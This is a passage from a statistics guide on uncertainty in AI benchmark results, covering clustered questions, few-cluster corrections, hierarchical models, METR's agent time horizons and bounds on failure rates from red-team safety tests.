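| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.0010 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.0029 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The median ICC is 0.001, which would be negligible on a benchmark with three questions per passage. Here the average cluster has 859 questions, so the design effect is 1 + 858 × ICC, and an ICC of 0.0012 doubles the variance. The ICC is small because results vary much more from question to question than from subject to subject, but the differences between subjects can still be large compared with the average gap. For ranks 8 and 9, an ICC of 0.001 means that the gap varies across subjects with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, while the average gap is 0.86. For ranks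 4 and 5, where the ICC is 0.036, the standard deviation is about 9 points around an average of 6.6, and the 12,032 questions give as precise an estimate of the gap as 382 independent ones would.

Design effects are smaller for pairs of models whose scores are more highly correlated. The four pairs with a correlation of at least 0.90 have design effects between 1.0 and 1.4, while the four pairs below 0.60 have design effects from 3.5 to 31.5. Several of the highly correlated pairs are closely related models, such as calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, which are probably strong and weak in the same subjects. Clustering by subject therefore matters most in comparisons between unrelated models.

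Clustering has a milder effect on significance than on power. Six of the nine gaps are significant at the 5% level under independence. With subjects as clusters, four remain clearly significant, including the gap between ranks 4 and 5, despite its design effect of 31.5. The gap between ranks 5 and 6 is no longer significant, with its p-value rising from 0.00005 to about 0.12. The gap between ranks 8 and 9 is almost exactly at the 1.96 threshold, which should be somewhat higher with only 14 clusters. Multiple testing matters less than clustering. A Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, without clustering, leaves four pairs unresolved.

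### How much the result depends on the clusters

An ICC estimated from 14 clusters is uncertain, so Kotawala checked the result in several ways, first by resampling the 14 subjects 1,000 times. Six pairs were unresolved in 55% of the resamples, five in 45%, and four in 0.1%.

This check varied only the ICC and kept each pair's accuracies and correlation fixed. Four pairs were already unresolved under independence, and a design effect can't fall below 1 in this procedure, so they had to stay unresolved in every resample. Three others stayed resolved in every resample, so the result varied for only two pairs. Ranks 5 and 6 were unresolved in 99.7% of resamples, and ranks 4 and 5 in 55%. A full resampling would also change the accuracy gaps. The clustered standard error of the 6.6-point gap between ranks 4 and 5 is about 2.5 points, so its N* is much less certain than the check implies.

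Leaving out one subject at a time gave a similar answer. Six pairs were unresolved in 11 of the 14 cases, and five when the subject left out was health, law or psychology. No single subject accounts for the whole increase from four unresolved pairs.

Changing the definition of a cluster had a larger effect:

| Clusters | Number | Unresolved pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 14 | 4 |
| Half-subjects | 28 | 5 |
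| Subjects | 14 | 6 |
| Quarters of the benchmark by difficulty | 4 | 9 |

The random groups are a useful control because they show that the method doesn't produce an increase by itself. The half-subjects are less informative. Kotawala split each subject into odd-numbered and even-numbered questions, but physics questions in different halves are as closely related as those in the same half. Treating the halves as independent clusters ignores that relation and roughly halves the design effect. With the same ICC and half the cluster size, separating ranks 4 and 5 would take only about 7,000 questions, which is enough to explain the drop from six to five.

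The difficulty quarters are a poor clustering for two reasons. They aren't a sample from a larger set of clusters, because every possible edition of the benchmark has a hardest quarter and an easiest one. They are also defined by the scores of the ten models being compared. Two models can't differ much on questions that nearly every model gets right, so any gap between them has to be concentrated in the harder quarters. The differences will therefore look clustered even if the authors wrote every question independently. The upper end of the range from five to nine reflects how the quarters were defined and isn't evidence that all nine comparisons are weak.

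A more basic problem is that the 14 subjects may not be a sample at all. Wang and colleagues created them by merging the 57 subjects of the older benchmark MMLU into broader categories, including "other". They didn't draw them from a longer list, and a new edition would probably cover the same ones. By the reasoning that applies to any grouping, the subjects are therefore strata for a claim about these fields.

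Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives the variance of a difference when the subjects are fixed:

Σ_j q_j² σ_j²/n_j,

where q_j is the weight of subject j in the overall score, σ_j² is the variance of the paired differences within that subject, and n_j is its number of questions. Variation in the gap between subjects doesn't appear in the formula. For ranks 4 and 5, the gap would be about 15 standard errors, compared with 2.6 when the subjects are a sample. Both figures are correct, but the first is evidence that one model is better on questions like these in these 14 subjects, and the second concerns how far that lead would extend to other subjects.

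Some researchers do want to make the broader claim. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) treats each MMLU subject as a separate task. It holds out ten random subjects as unseen tests and uses the other 47 to predict the range of ranks a model might have on a new subject. Kotawala fairly calls the clustered result a sensitivity analysis. It shows that two of the nine rankings depend on treating the mix of subjects as fixed, though even with a fixed mix, questions within a subject may share unrecorded sources.

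### Equal weight for items or for clusters

Miller's formula applies to the average over items, in which a passage with 30 questions counts ten times as much as a passage with three. An analyst can instead compute the average difference in each cluster and run an ordinary t-test on those averages, as *DiagnosticIQ* did with its rules. This accounts for the clustering and is easy to explain, but it gives every cluster equal weight, so it may not test the same average difference as Miller's formula.

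Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) illustrate the change with an imaginary medical trial in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*. Three small hospitals have 10 patients each and a treatment effect of 5, and three large ones have 100 patients each and an effect of 1. The effect averages 1.4 across patients and 3 across hospitals. For a difference in means, the two averages differ only if the effect varies with cluster size. This could happen in a reading benchmark if long passages have more questions and one model is better at long texts.

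The right weighting depends on the claim being made. Kahan and colleagues would weight patients equally to learn how many deaths a programme prevents, and hospitals equally to learn whether it changes how hospitals work. Similarly, weighting questions equally suits a claim about the questions already in a benchmark. Weighting passages equally makes more sense if the number of questions per passage is arbitrary and the claim is about a typical passage. A company that knows what its users ask can set the weights to match.

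A mixed model with a random intercept for each cluster weights clusters by both their size and the ICC, so its estimate generally falls between the average per participant and the average per cluster. Kahan and colleagues show that when the effect varies with cluster size, this estimate is biased for both averages, however large the sample. To estimate the average per participant, they recommend ordinary regression with clustered standard errors, which corresponds to Miller's approach for items. For the average per cluster, they recommend an unweighted analysis of cluster averages.

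Hait reanalysed the MMLU results of 15 models and found that their ranking was the same whether subjects or questions were weighted equally. The gap between the top two, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, was 9.8 points with equal weight per subject and 10.7 with equal weight per question. Llama-3 led in all 57 subjects, by between 0.3 and 31.6 points, so no set of weights could have reversed their order. But for two models with opposite strengths, such as InternMath and Llama-2-70B, the choice of weights can change which one scores higher.

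## What to do when there are few clusters

A clustered standard error uses only G cluster totals to estimate how much clusters differ, however many items those clusters contain. This hardly matters with hundreds of clusters of similar size. With ten clusters, or with fifty of which one is very large, the standard error tends to be too small.

### Two errors in the usual interval

Suppose there are G clusters of equal size, and let τ² be the variance of a cluster's average score. The overall mean then has variance τ²/G. The clustered formula estimates this as

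Σ_c (s̄_c − s̄)²/G².

This sum uses deviations from the observed mean s̄ because the true mean is unknown. The observed mean minimizes the sum of squares, so the sum averages (G − 1)τ² instead of Gτ². The estimated variance is therefore (G − 1)/G of the true variance on average.

The estimated standard error also varies from sample to sample. If the clusters in a benchmark happen to resemble one another, the estimate is too small and a test rejects the null hypothesis too easily. A multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for this variation because it is derived as if the standard error were known. When the cluster averages are normally distributed, the right multiplier comes from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of clusters.

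The table gives the exact false-positive rates of a nominal 5% test under these assumptions.

| Clusters | Rejected with the uncorrected variance and 1.96 | Rejected with the variance × G/(G − 1) and 1.96 | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.8% | 14.5% | 3.18 |
| 6 | 13.4% | 10.7% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.2% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 7.1% | 6.5% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.6% | 2.01 |

The first remedy is to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1) and use the t multiplier. For equal clusters with normally distributed averages, this brings the false-positive rate down to exactly 5%. Most statistical packages apply the variance correction, known as CR1, but an analyst who codes Miller's formula by hand has to add it.

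In the earlier example of four passages with three questions each, the shortcut gave a standard error of 0.186 and an interval of ±36 points. The correction raises the standard error to 0.215, and the multiplier of 3.18 widens the interval to ±68 points. Around a score of 50%, that interval is so wide that we can infer almost nothing about the model's accuracy on other passages.

### Why fifty clusters can be too few

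Cameron and Miller (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters, although Didenko and colleagues cite them for a standard minimum of about 50. *Pitfalls When Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data* adds that standard errors tend to be too small when cluster sizes vary a lot.

A large cluster causes trouble because it pulls the overall mean towards its own mean. Let w_c be the share of all items in cluster c. The cluster's deviation from the overall mean is (1 − w_c) times its deviation from the mean of the items in the other clusters. If a cluster contains half the items, its deviation shrinks by half and its squared deviation by three quarters.

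Two bias-corrected variances undo this shrinkage before squaring the cluster totals. For a plain mean they are simple:

- CR2 divides each cluster's total deviation by √(1 − w_c). This removes the bias exactly if the items are in fact independent, or if the clusters are equal in size.
- CR3 divides it by 1 − w_c, which amounts to comparing each cluster with the mean of all the others. The usual version then multiplies the variance by (G − 1)/G.

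Suppose a benchmark has 50 clusters, with half the items in one cluster and the rest split equally among the other 49. Suppose also that differences between clusters are much larger than differences within them, so every cluster's average has about the same variance regardless of its size. The averages are assumed to be normally distributed. The table compares the methods for a nominal 5% test.

| Variance | Multiplier | Average estimate as a share of the true variance | True nulls rejected |
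|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.96 | 27% | 38% |
| CR1 | 2.01 | 28% | 34% |
| CR2 | 2.01 | 52% | 12% |
| CR3 | 2.01 | 100% | 6% |

With 50 clusters, CR1 and the t distribution barely help, because they depend only on the number of clusters. The estimate is really about as precise as one from four equal clusters, since 1/Σw_c² is 3.9. Both that figure and the largest cluster's share are better warning signs than G. KinyaMed is similarly uneven, with one sentence supplying half the rows.

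Similar trouble arises when the claim concerns a property that few clusters have. Suppose a researcher compares 28 ordinary templates with two that use a new wording. The estimated uncertainty about the new wording then depends on the difference between those two templates, even though there are 30 in total. With only one such template, the regression fits its average exactly, so its residuals sum to zero and the estimated uncertainty doesn't account for that template's peculiarities.

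### The wild cluster bootstrap and sign flips

The ordinary cluster bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because it resamples the same few clusters and measures their spread around the same observed mean. Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed the wild cluster bootstrap in 2008. In their simulations, it performed well with as few as five clusters. It keeps every cluster and randomly reverses signs instead. To test whether two models have the same average score:

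1. Compute each item's paired difference, the mean difference, and its t statistic from the clustered standard error.
2. Toss a coin for each cluster. On tails, reverse the sign of every difference in that cluster.
3. Recompute the mean, the clustered standard error and the t statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, or go through all 2^G combinations of signs if G is small.
5. The p-value is the share of t statistics at least as large in absolute value as the original one.

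Flipping the signs of a whole cluster together preserves the correlation within it. In a regression, the analyst first fits the model without the effect under test. Then, for each draw of random signs, the analyst multiplies each cluster's residuals by that cluster's sign, adds them back to the fitted values, and refits the full regression.

For a single mean, this procedure is a sign-flip test. If the models are equally good and each cluster's total difference is as likely to be +x as −x, every combination of signs is equally likely. The test is then exact for any number of clusters of any sizes, even if the differences aren't normally distributed, provided the analyst goes through all the combinations.

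Suppose model A leads model B by 4, 7, 2, 5, 9 and 3 points on six equal clusters, for an average lead of 5 points. The uncorrected standard error is 0.97 points, which gives a p-value below one in a million under a normal distribution. The corrected standard error is 1.06 points, which gives p = 0.005 under a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. A sign-flip test gives p = 2/64, or 0.031, because only two of the 64 sign combinations, all plus and all minus, produce an average as far from zero as the observed 5 points.

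With six clusters, the smallest two-sided p-value the sign-flip test can give is 2/64, or about 0.031. With five, the minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. The t-test can give much smaller p-values, but only by assuming normality, which can't be confirmed with five or six clusters. Some versions of the wild bootstrap multiply each cluster's residuals by one of six values instead of ±1. This allows more distinct p-values, but the test is no longer exact.

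A permutation test suits comparisons between two sets of clusters, such as algebra and geometry templates. The analyst shuffles the labels among whole clusters and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one. With three clusters in each set, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With four in each, there are 70 ways, and the smallest p-value is 0.029.

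*Pitfalls When Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data* reports that the wild bootstrap generally works better than t-tests, but that its otherwise best variant rejects far too rarely when very few clusters received the treatment. Other bootstrap methods reject far too often in that case. If only two templates use a new wording, the practical solution is to write more templates with that wording.

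### Small benchmarks and the normal approximation

Having few independent observations causes problems even without clustering. Miller recommends normal-approximation intervals for any evaluation with a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues object that many new benchmarks are too small for these intervals, because expert-written questions are expensive. Their examples are MLE-Bench, with 75 machine learning competitions, and the mathematics competition AIME, with 15 problems.

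One simulation measured how often intervals contain the true accuracy. It drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks.

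Normal intervals are particularly unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of answering 100 independent questions all correctly. When it does, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that some normal intervals collapsed this way and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

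For independent right-or-wrong scores, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With a uniform prior and S correct answers out of N, the posterior distribution of the accuracy is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% interval. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both intervals have a lower limit of 84%. The exact binomial interval also has adequate coverage but is wider than necessary.

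A simulation of clustered questions tested interval methods on benchmarks with 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five questions each. On the smaller benchmarks, normal intervals contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level, even with Miller's clustered standard error. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster had the right coverage at every size.

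That simulation favoured the Bayesian model in two ways. The data came from the same prior that the model used, and 95% Bayesian intervals then contain the truth 95% of the time by construction. The researchers also gave the clustered normal intervals neither the G/(G − 1) correction nor a t multiplier, having found no readily available non-Bayesian method for this kind of data. These corrections would have made up part of the shortfall in coverage, but not all of it, because no multiplier can widen an interval whose standard error is zero.

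Further simulations give stronger evidence for the Bayesian approach. Bowyer and colleagues drew the overall accuracies from three other distributions, or fixed them at 50%, 80% or 95%, but kept the uniform prior in the analysis. The clustered Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage. For independent questions, a mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide on small benchmarks, but this excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

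Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than the title *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* suggests. They accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions and deliberately avoid naming a cutoff. Miller's clustered examples have 250, 588 and 1,045 clusters. With 250 equal clusters, the correction missing from his formula changes the standard error by 0.2%. His approach works well with this many clusters unless a few of them dominate or the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

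A claim about new sources needs a large number of clusters, so LoCoMo, with 1,985 questions about ten conversations, is a small benchmark for such a claim. A Wilson interval over the questions would not account for the clustering, because it treats them as independent. A t interval over conversations is a better start, and a hierarchical model is an alternative.

### Hierarchical models and partial pooling

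A hierarchical, or multilevel, model describes the clusters as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the individual clusters. Bowyer and colleagues use this one for right-or-wrong scores:

- θ ~ Uniform(0, 1), the model's overall accuracy
- d ~ Gamma(1, 1), which controls how similar the clusters are
- θ_c ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), the accuracy on cluster c
- Y_c ~ Binomial(m_c, θ_c), the number of correct answers among the m_c questions in cluster c.

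The larger d is, the closer each θ_c stays to θ. The ICC between two answers in the same cluster is 1/(1 + d), so d determines ρ in the design-effect formula.

To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior and weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed cluster totals. They then resample the values of θ in proportion to these weights and take percentiles of the resampled values. This takes a fraction of a second.

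For given values of θ and d, the best estimate of a cluster's accuracy is

(Y_c + dθ)/(m_c + d).

This is a weighted average of the cluster's own score, with weight m_c/(m_c + d), and the overall accuracy, with weight d/(m_c + d). Statisticians call it partial pooling. Suppose the overall accuracy is 70% and the ICC is 0.3, so d is 2.33. If a model solves all five variants of a template, the estimate is 90%, since five successes are partly luck. If it solves all 20 variants of a template, the estimate rises to 97%. With an ICC of 0.1, the clusters are more alike, and the estimate after five successes out of five is only 81%.

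Partial pooling improves the estimates for individual clusters, but it adds no information about clusters outside the benchmark. The uncertainty in θ still depends on how much the clusters vary, which is hard to estimate from only a few. If five equal clusters have normally distributed averages with an observed standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 6 to 29 points. Within that range, the width of the final interval depends largely on the prior.

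The Gamma(1, 1) prior is weighted toward strong clustering, with an average ICC of about 0.6 and a probability of less than 2% that the ICC is below 0.2. RACE-H's ICC of about 0.1 would therefore be very unlikely under this prior. RACE-H has 1,045 passages, enough for the data to outweigh the prior, but with six passages the interval would probably be too wide. In the simulations with fixed accuracies, Bowyer and colleagues still drew d from this distribution, so those runs don't test what happens when the prior is wrong about clustering.

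A prior that strongly favours identical clusters makes intervals too narrow because it pulls the standard error back towards the naive one. A mixed model that estimates the between-cluster variance as exactly zero has the same problem. With few clusters, an analyst can base the prior on ICCs from similar benchmarks and report how the interval changes under two or three reasonable alternatives. If the conclusion depends on which prior is used, the data from the clusters don't support it on their own.

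Multilevel regressions extend the idea to several language models at once. A typical one sets

log-odds that model a answers item i in cluster c correctly = μ + α_a + u_c + v_ac,

where α_a is the model's overall ability, and u_c and v_ac are the shared and model-specific cluster effects from the comparison of two models. Both come from normal distributions with unknown variances. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian regressions of this general kind, and NIST's AI 800-3 uses generalized linear mixed models, a closely related family. In either case the analyst still has to choose the terms, and a comparison of models needs v_ac.

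### When the models are the few clusters

Many papers make claims about language models in general, for example that they flatter users more in one language than in another. The models in such a study are a sample, and each model's answers form a cluster. Adding prompts therefore reduces the variance only up to a point, just as adding variants of a template does. If the effect has variance τ² across models and the study has M models, the variance of the average effect can't fall below τ²/M, no matter how many prompts it uses.

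Suppose a researcher tests twelve models on 10,000 prompts each. The average effect is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points across models. The standard error is 5/√12, or 1.44 points, so the effect is 2.08 standard errors from zero. A normal test gives p = 0.04, but a t-test with 11 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.06. Treating all 120,000 answers as independent would make the evidence look overwhelming.

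Didenko and colleagues put the false-positive rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% for panels of 11 to 20 models, slightly above the 7% to 9% that the t distribution gives for a plain average with the uncorrected variance. They also say that ranking language models requires treating the models as clusters, but this is necessary only when the claim extends to models outside the panel. A ranking of eleven named models concerns only those eleven, so the relevant uncertainty comes from the items.

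Twelve models may form fewer than twelve clusters, since several often share a developer, a base model or training data. If the twelve come from four developers and the researcher clusters by developer, a sign-flip test can't produce a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125. The researcher can then report the effect for each model and the number of developers whose models show it, without giving a p-value for language models in general.

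A panel of models is usually not a random sample. Researchers pick well-known models that are available when the study begins, so a t interval over those models doesn't allow for later models behaving differently.

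## Agent tasks and tests for rare failures

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and works through many steps, for example to find and fix a bug in a program. Agent benchmarks tend to be small, because a task that takes a skilled person several hours is expensive to build and to time. Researchers usually run each task several times and often group similar tasks into families. The results then have three levels, with runs grouped by task and tasks grouped by family.

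### Why more runs help so little

Let σ_F² be the variance between families in an agent's chance of success, σ_T² the variance between tasks in the same family, and σ_R² the average variance between runs of the same task. With F families, T tasks per family and R runs per task, the average success rate has variance

σ_F²/F + σ_T²/(FT) + σ_R²/(FTR)

if the claim extends to new families. Extra runs shrink only the last term, as with repeated answers to one question.

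That term is often small. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how an agent based on GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success was 1, 0 and ½ in the three groups, the variance between tasks was 1/6 and the variance between runs was 1/12, so the ICC between two runs of a task was 2/3. The real figure may be somewhat lower, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will often pass every run.

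The table applies these numbers to a suite about the size of METR's, on the assumption that half of the variance between tasks lies between families.

| Families | Tasks per family | Runs per task | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | 1 | 4.17 |
| 80 | 3 | 8 | 3.78 |
| 80 | 3 | Unlimited | 3.73 |
| 80 | 6 | 8 | 3.52 |
| 160 | 3 | 8 | 2.68 |

With 80 families of three tasks and eight runs per task, the 1,920 runs carry about as much information as 175 independent ones. An analyst who treated all 1,920 as independent would report a standard error of 1.14 points.

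Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found similar redundancy in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. If runs had been independent given the task's length, the figure would have been about 60%.

### How METR computes its intervals

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted a curve for each model:

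probability of success = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task.

The confidence intervals come from a three-level bootstrap:

1. Draw families at random with replacement.
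2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw runs with replacement.
4. Refit the curve and record the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this resampling 10,000 times. METR (2026) described the same procedure in March 2026 for about 230 tasks in 80 families, with the weights recomputed for every resample.

Resampling whole families accounts for clustering. Resampling again within each family counts some noise twice, as resampling answers within questions does. Suppose each family has three tasks with many runs each, and the variance between families equals the variance between tasks within them. Resampling tasks as well as families would then widen an interval for the average success rate by about 8%. Making the interval too wide is safer than making it too narrow.

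METR's intervals are wide, often a factor of 2 in both directions. A comment on *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, gives an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

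The curve's shallow slope helps to explain this width. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on tasks at the old horizon only from 50% to about 64%. A 14-point error in the success rate near the horizon, which is easy to make with a few dozen tasks, therefore changes the estimated horizon by a factor of 2.

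The upper limits are especially high for the best models because the suite has few tasks they fail. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

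The growth rate of time horizons is less uncertain than any one model's horizon, because much of the error from the choice of tasks affects all models alike and cancels in comparisons. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Overlapping intervals are poor evidence that two models are equally capable, because METR resamples tasks separately for each model and its published intervals therefore don't include this cancellation. A proper comparison would use the same resampled task families for both models and compute an interval for the ratio of their horizons.

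### What the intervals leave out

The bootstrap estimates how much a horizon would vary with a different set of tasks, assuming the curve has the right shape and the task lengths are correct. Several reanalyses relaxed those two assumptions.

Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty depend on task length through a flexible curve shared by all models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Their estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. In tests that held out whole families, their curve had better point estimates than a standard logistic curve on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

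METR's own checks of more recent models lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%, though the new values were generally within the published intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When it removed the 34 publicly available tasks from the suite of 228, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks on which the model did very well.

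*How to game the METR plot* criticizes drawing conclusions about the pace of AI from "just 14 samples". It gives the earlier example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes because it solved none of those lasting two to four hours.

The task lengths are estimates, often from a few people or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error would matter more, since one as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

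*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Assuming exponential growth, it estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. But three other growth curves fit the data about equally well, and their forecasts are years apart. The interval doesn't include this uncertainty because it assumes that growth is exponential.

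The same post argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR ignored variation in difficulty among tasks of equal length. METR researchers replied that a curve fitted to all tasks of each length already reflects that variation. The author then withdrew the claim that METR's method describes only a typical task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models, so the data don't settle this question.

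### Coding tasks from a few repositories

SWE-bench Verified, an industry standard for coding agents when Kwa and colleagues used it in 2025, has tasks from 12 repositories, including Matplotlib and Django. Clustering by repository had a modest effect in the one measurement already described, but that measurement was of the share of close pairs of agents. A single agent's success rate may have a different design effect, and 12 clusters are too few to estimate it well.

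The estimate is even less reliable if one repository supplies a large share of the tasks, and adding tasks from that repository would not help. A benchmark meant to support claims about software in general needs more repositories, even if each one supplies only a few tasks.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified results. These horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's time estimates, which assume a programmer who knows the code well, may be too low for its easier tasks. Resampling tasks or repositories can't account for such a gap, because every resample uses times estimated the same way.

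Changing a suite can also change what it measures. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better set of tasks (METR, 2026).

### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often look for rare failures. If a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, every score is the same, so the naive and clustered standard errors are both zero. But the model might still fail on one request in a thousand.

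If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the "rule of three" gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the failure rate. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 prompts would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

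Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 trials. METR (2026) likewise estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon for agents would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Without that diversity, the suite could miss the kind of task that causes the agent to fail in actual use.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 40 families of 25 paraphrases each, with an ICC of 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, the effective sample size is 294, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 1.0%.

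This is only a first approximation. The ICC has to come from another source, because a test without failures contains no information about it. The variation is zero both between and within families, so the usual estimator gives 0/0.

Kaur points out that dividing n by the design effect is also inexact. The design effect corrects a variance, whereas the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. That probability depends on how failures are spread across families, and very different patterns can have the same ICC. The table gives the bound for several of these patterns, with no failures in the 40 families.

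| ICC | How failures are spread | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independently across prompts | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | A tenth of failures are in families that always fail, and the rest are scattered | 0.33% |
| 0.1 | Family failure rates follow a beta distribution | 0.61% |
| 0.1 | A few families fail on about 11% of prompts, and the others never fail | 0.82% |
| 0.1 | Not specified; n divided by the design effect | 1.0% |
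| 1 | Every family always fails or never fails | 7.2% |

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which uses a beta distribution for family failure rates, as in the hierarchical model for small benchmarks. For rare failures, dividing n by the design effect gives a higher bound than any pattern with the same ICC, so the bound is conservative if the ICC is right.

A wrong ICC can cause a larger error. Raising the ICC from 0.1 to 0.3 doubles the beta-binomial bound to 1.2% and raises the design-effect bound to 2.4%. A researcher who can't justify a choice of ICC can count each family as one trial. Forty families without a failure then give a bound of 7.2%, which holds for any ICC if the families are an independent sample. Lowering that bound to 0.3% would take about 1,000 families without a failure, however many prompts each contains.

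### How much a clean result should change beliefs

An upper bound describes which failure rates a clean result rules out. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, from July 2026, also asks how far the result should move someone's beliefs. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur compares a hypothesis of elevated risk, with failure rate p_u, to one of acceptable risk, with a lower rate p_s. After n independent prompts without a failure, the odds of elevated risk are multiplied by

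[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. Suppose elevated risk means a failure rate of 1% and acceptable risk means 0.5%. Passing all 520 then multiplies the odds that a model's risk is elevated rather than acceptable by 0.07. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 0.77, because a model would probably pass every prompt at either rate.

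The next table gives the number of independent prompts Kaur calculates for two standards of evidence, where acceptable risk means half the elevated rate.

| Elevated failure rate | Clean result lowers the odds tenfold | An elevated-risk model passes less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 29,956 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, because most are large enough to be informative about failures that occur once in a hundred prompts. But they are far too small to tell us much about failures that occur once in ten thousand. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, a run with no failures can't even halve the odds of elevated risk when the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%.

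Comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur estimates that a one-sided test requires about 3,700 prompts per model to detect a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. With 520 prompts, the power is only 23%.

Kaur also finds that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. At an elevated rate of 1%, for example, we would expect about five failures under the elevated-risk hypothesis and two or three under the acceptable-risk hypothesis. One failure is therefore also evidence for acceptable risk, though weaker evidence than no failures.

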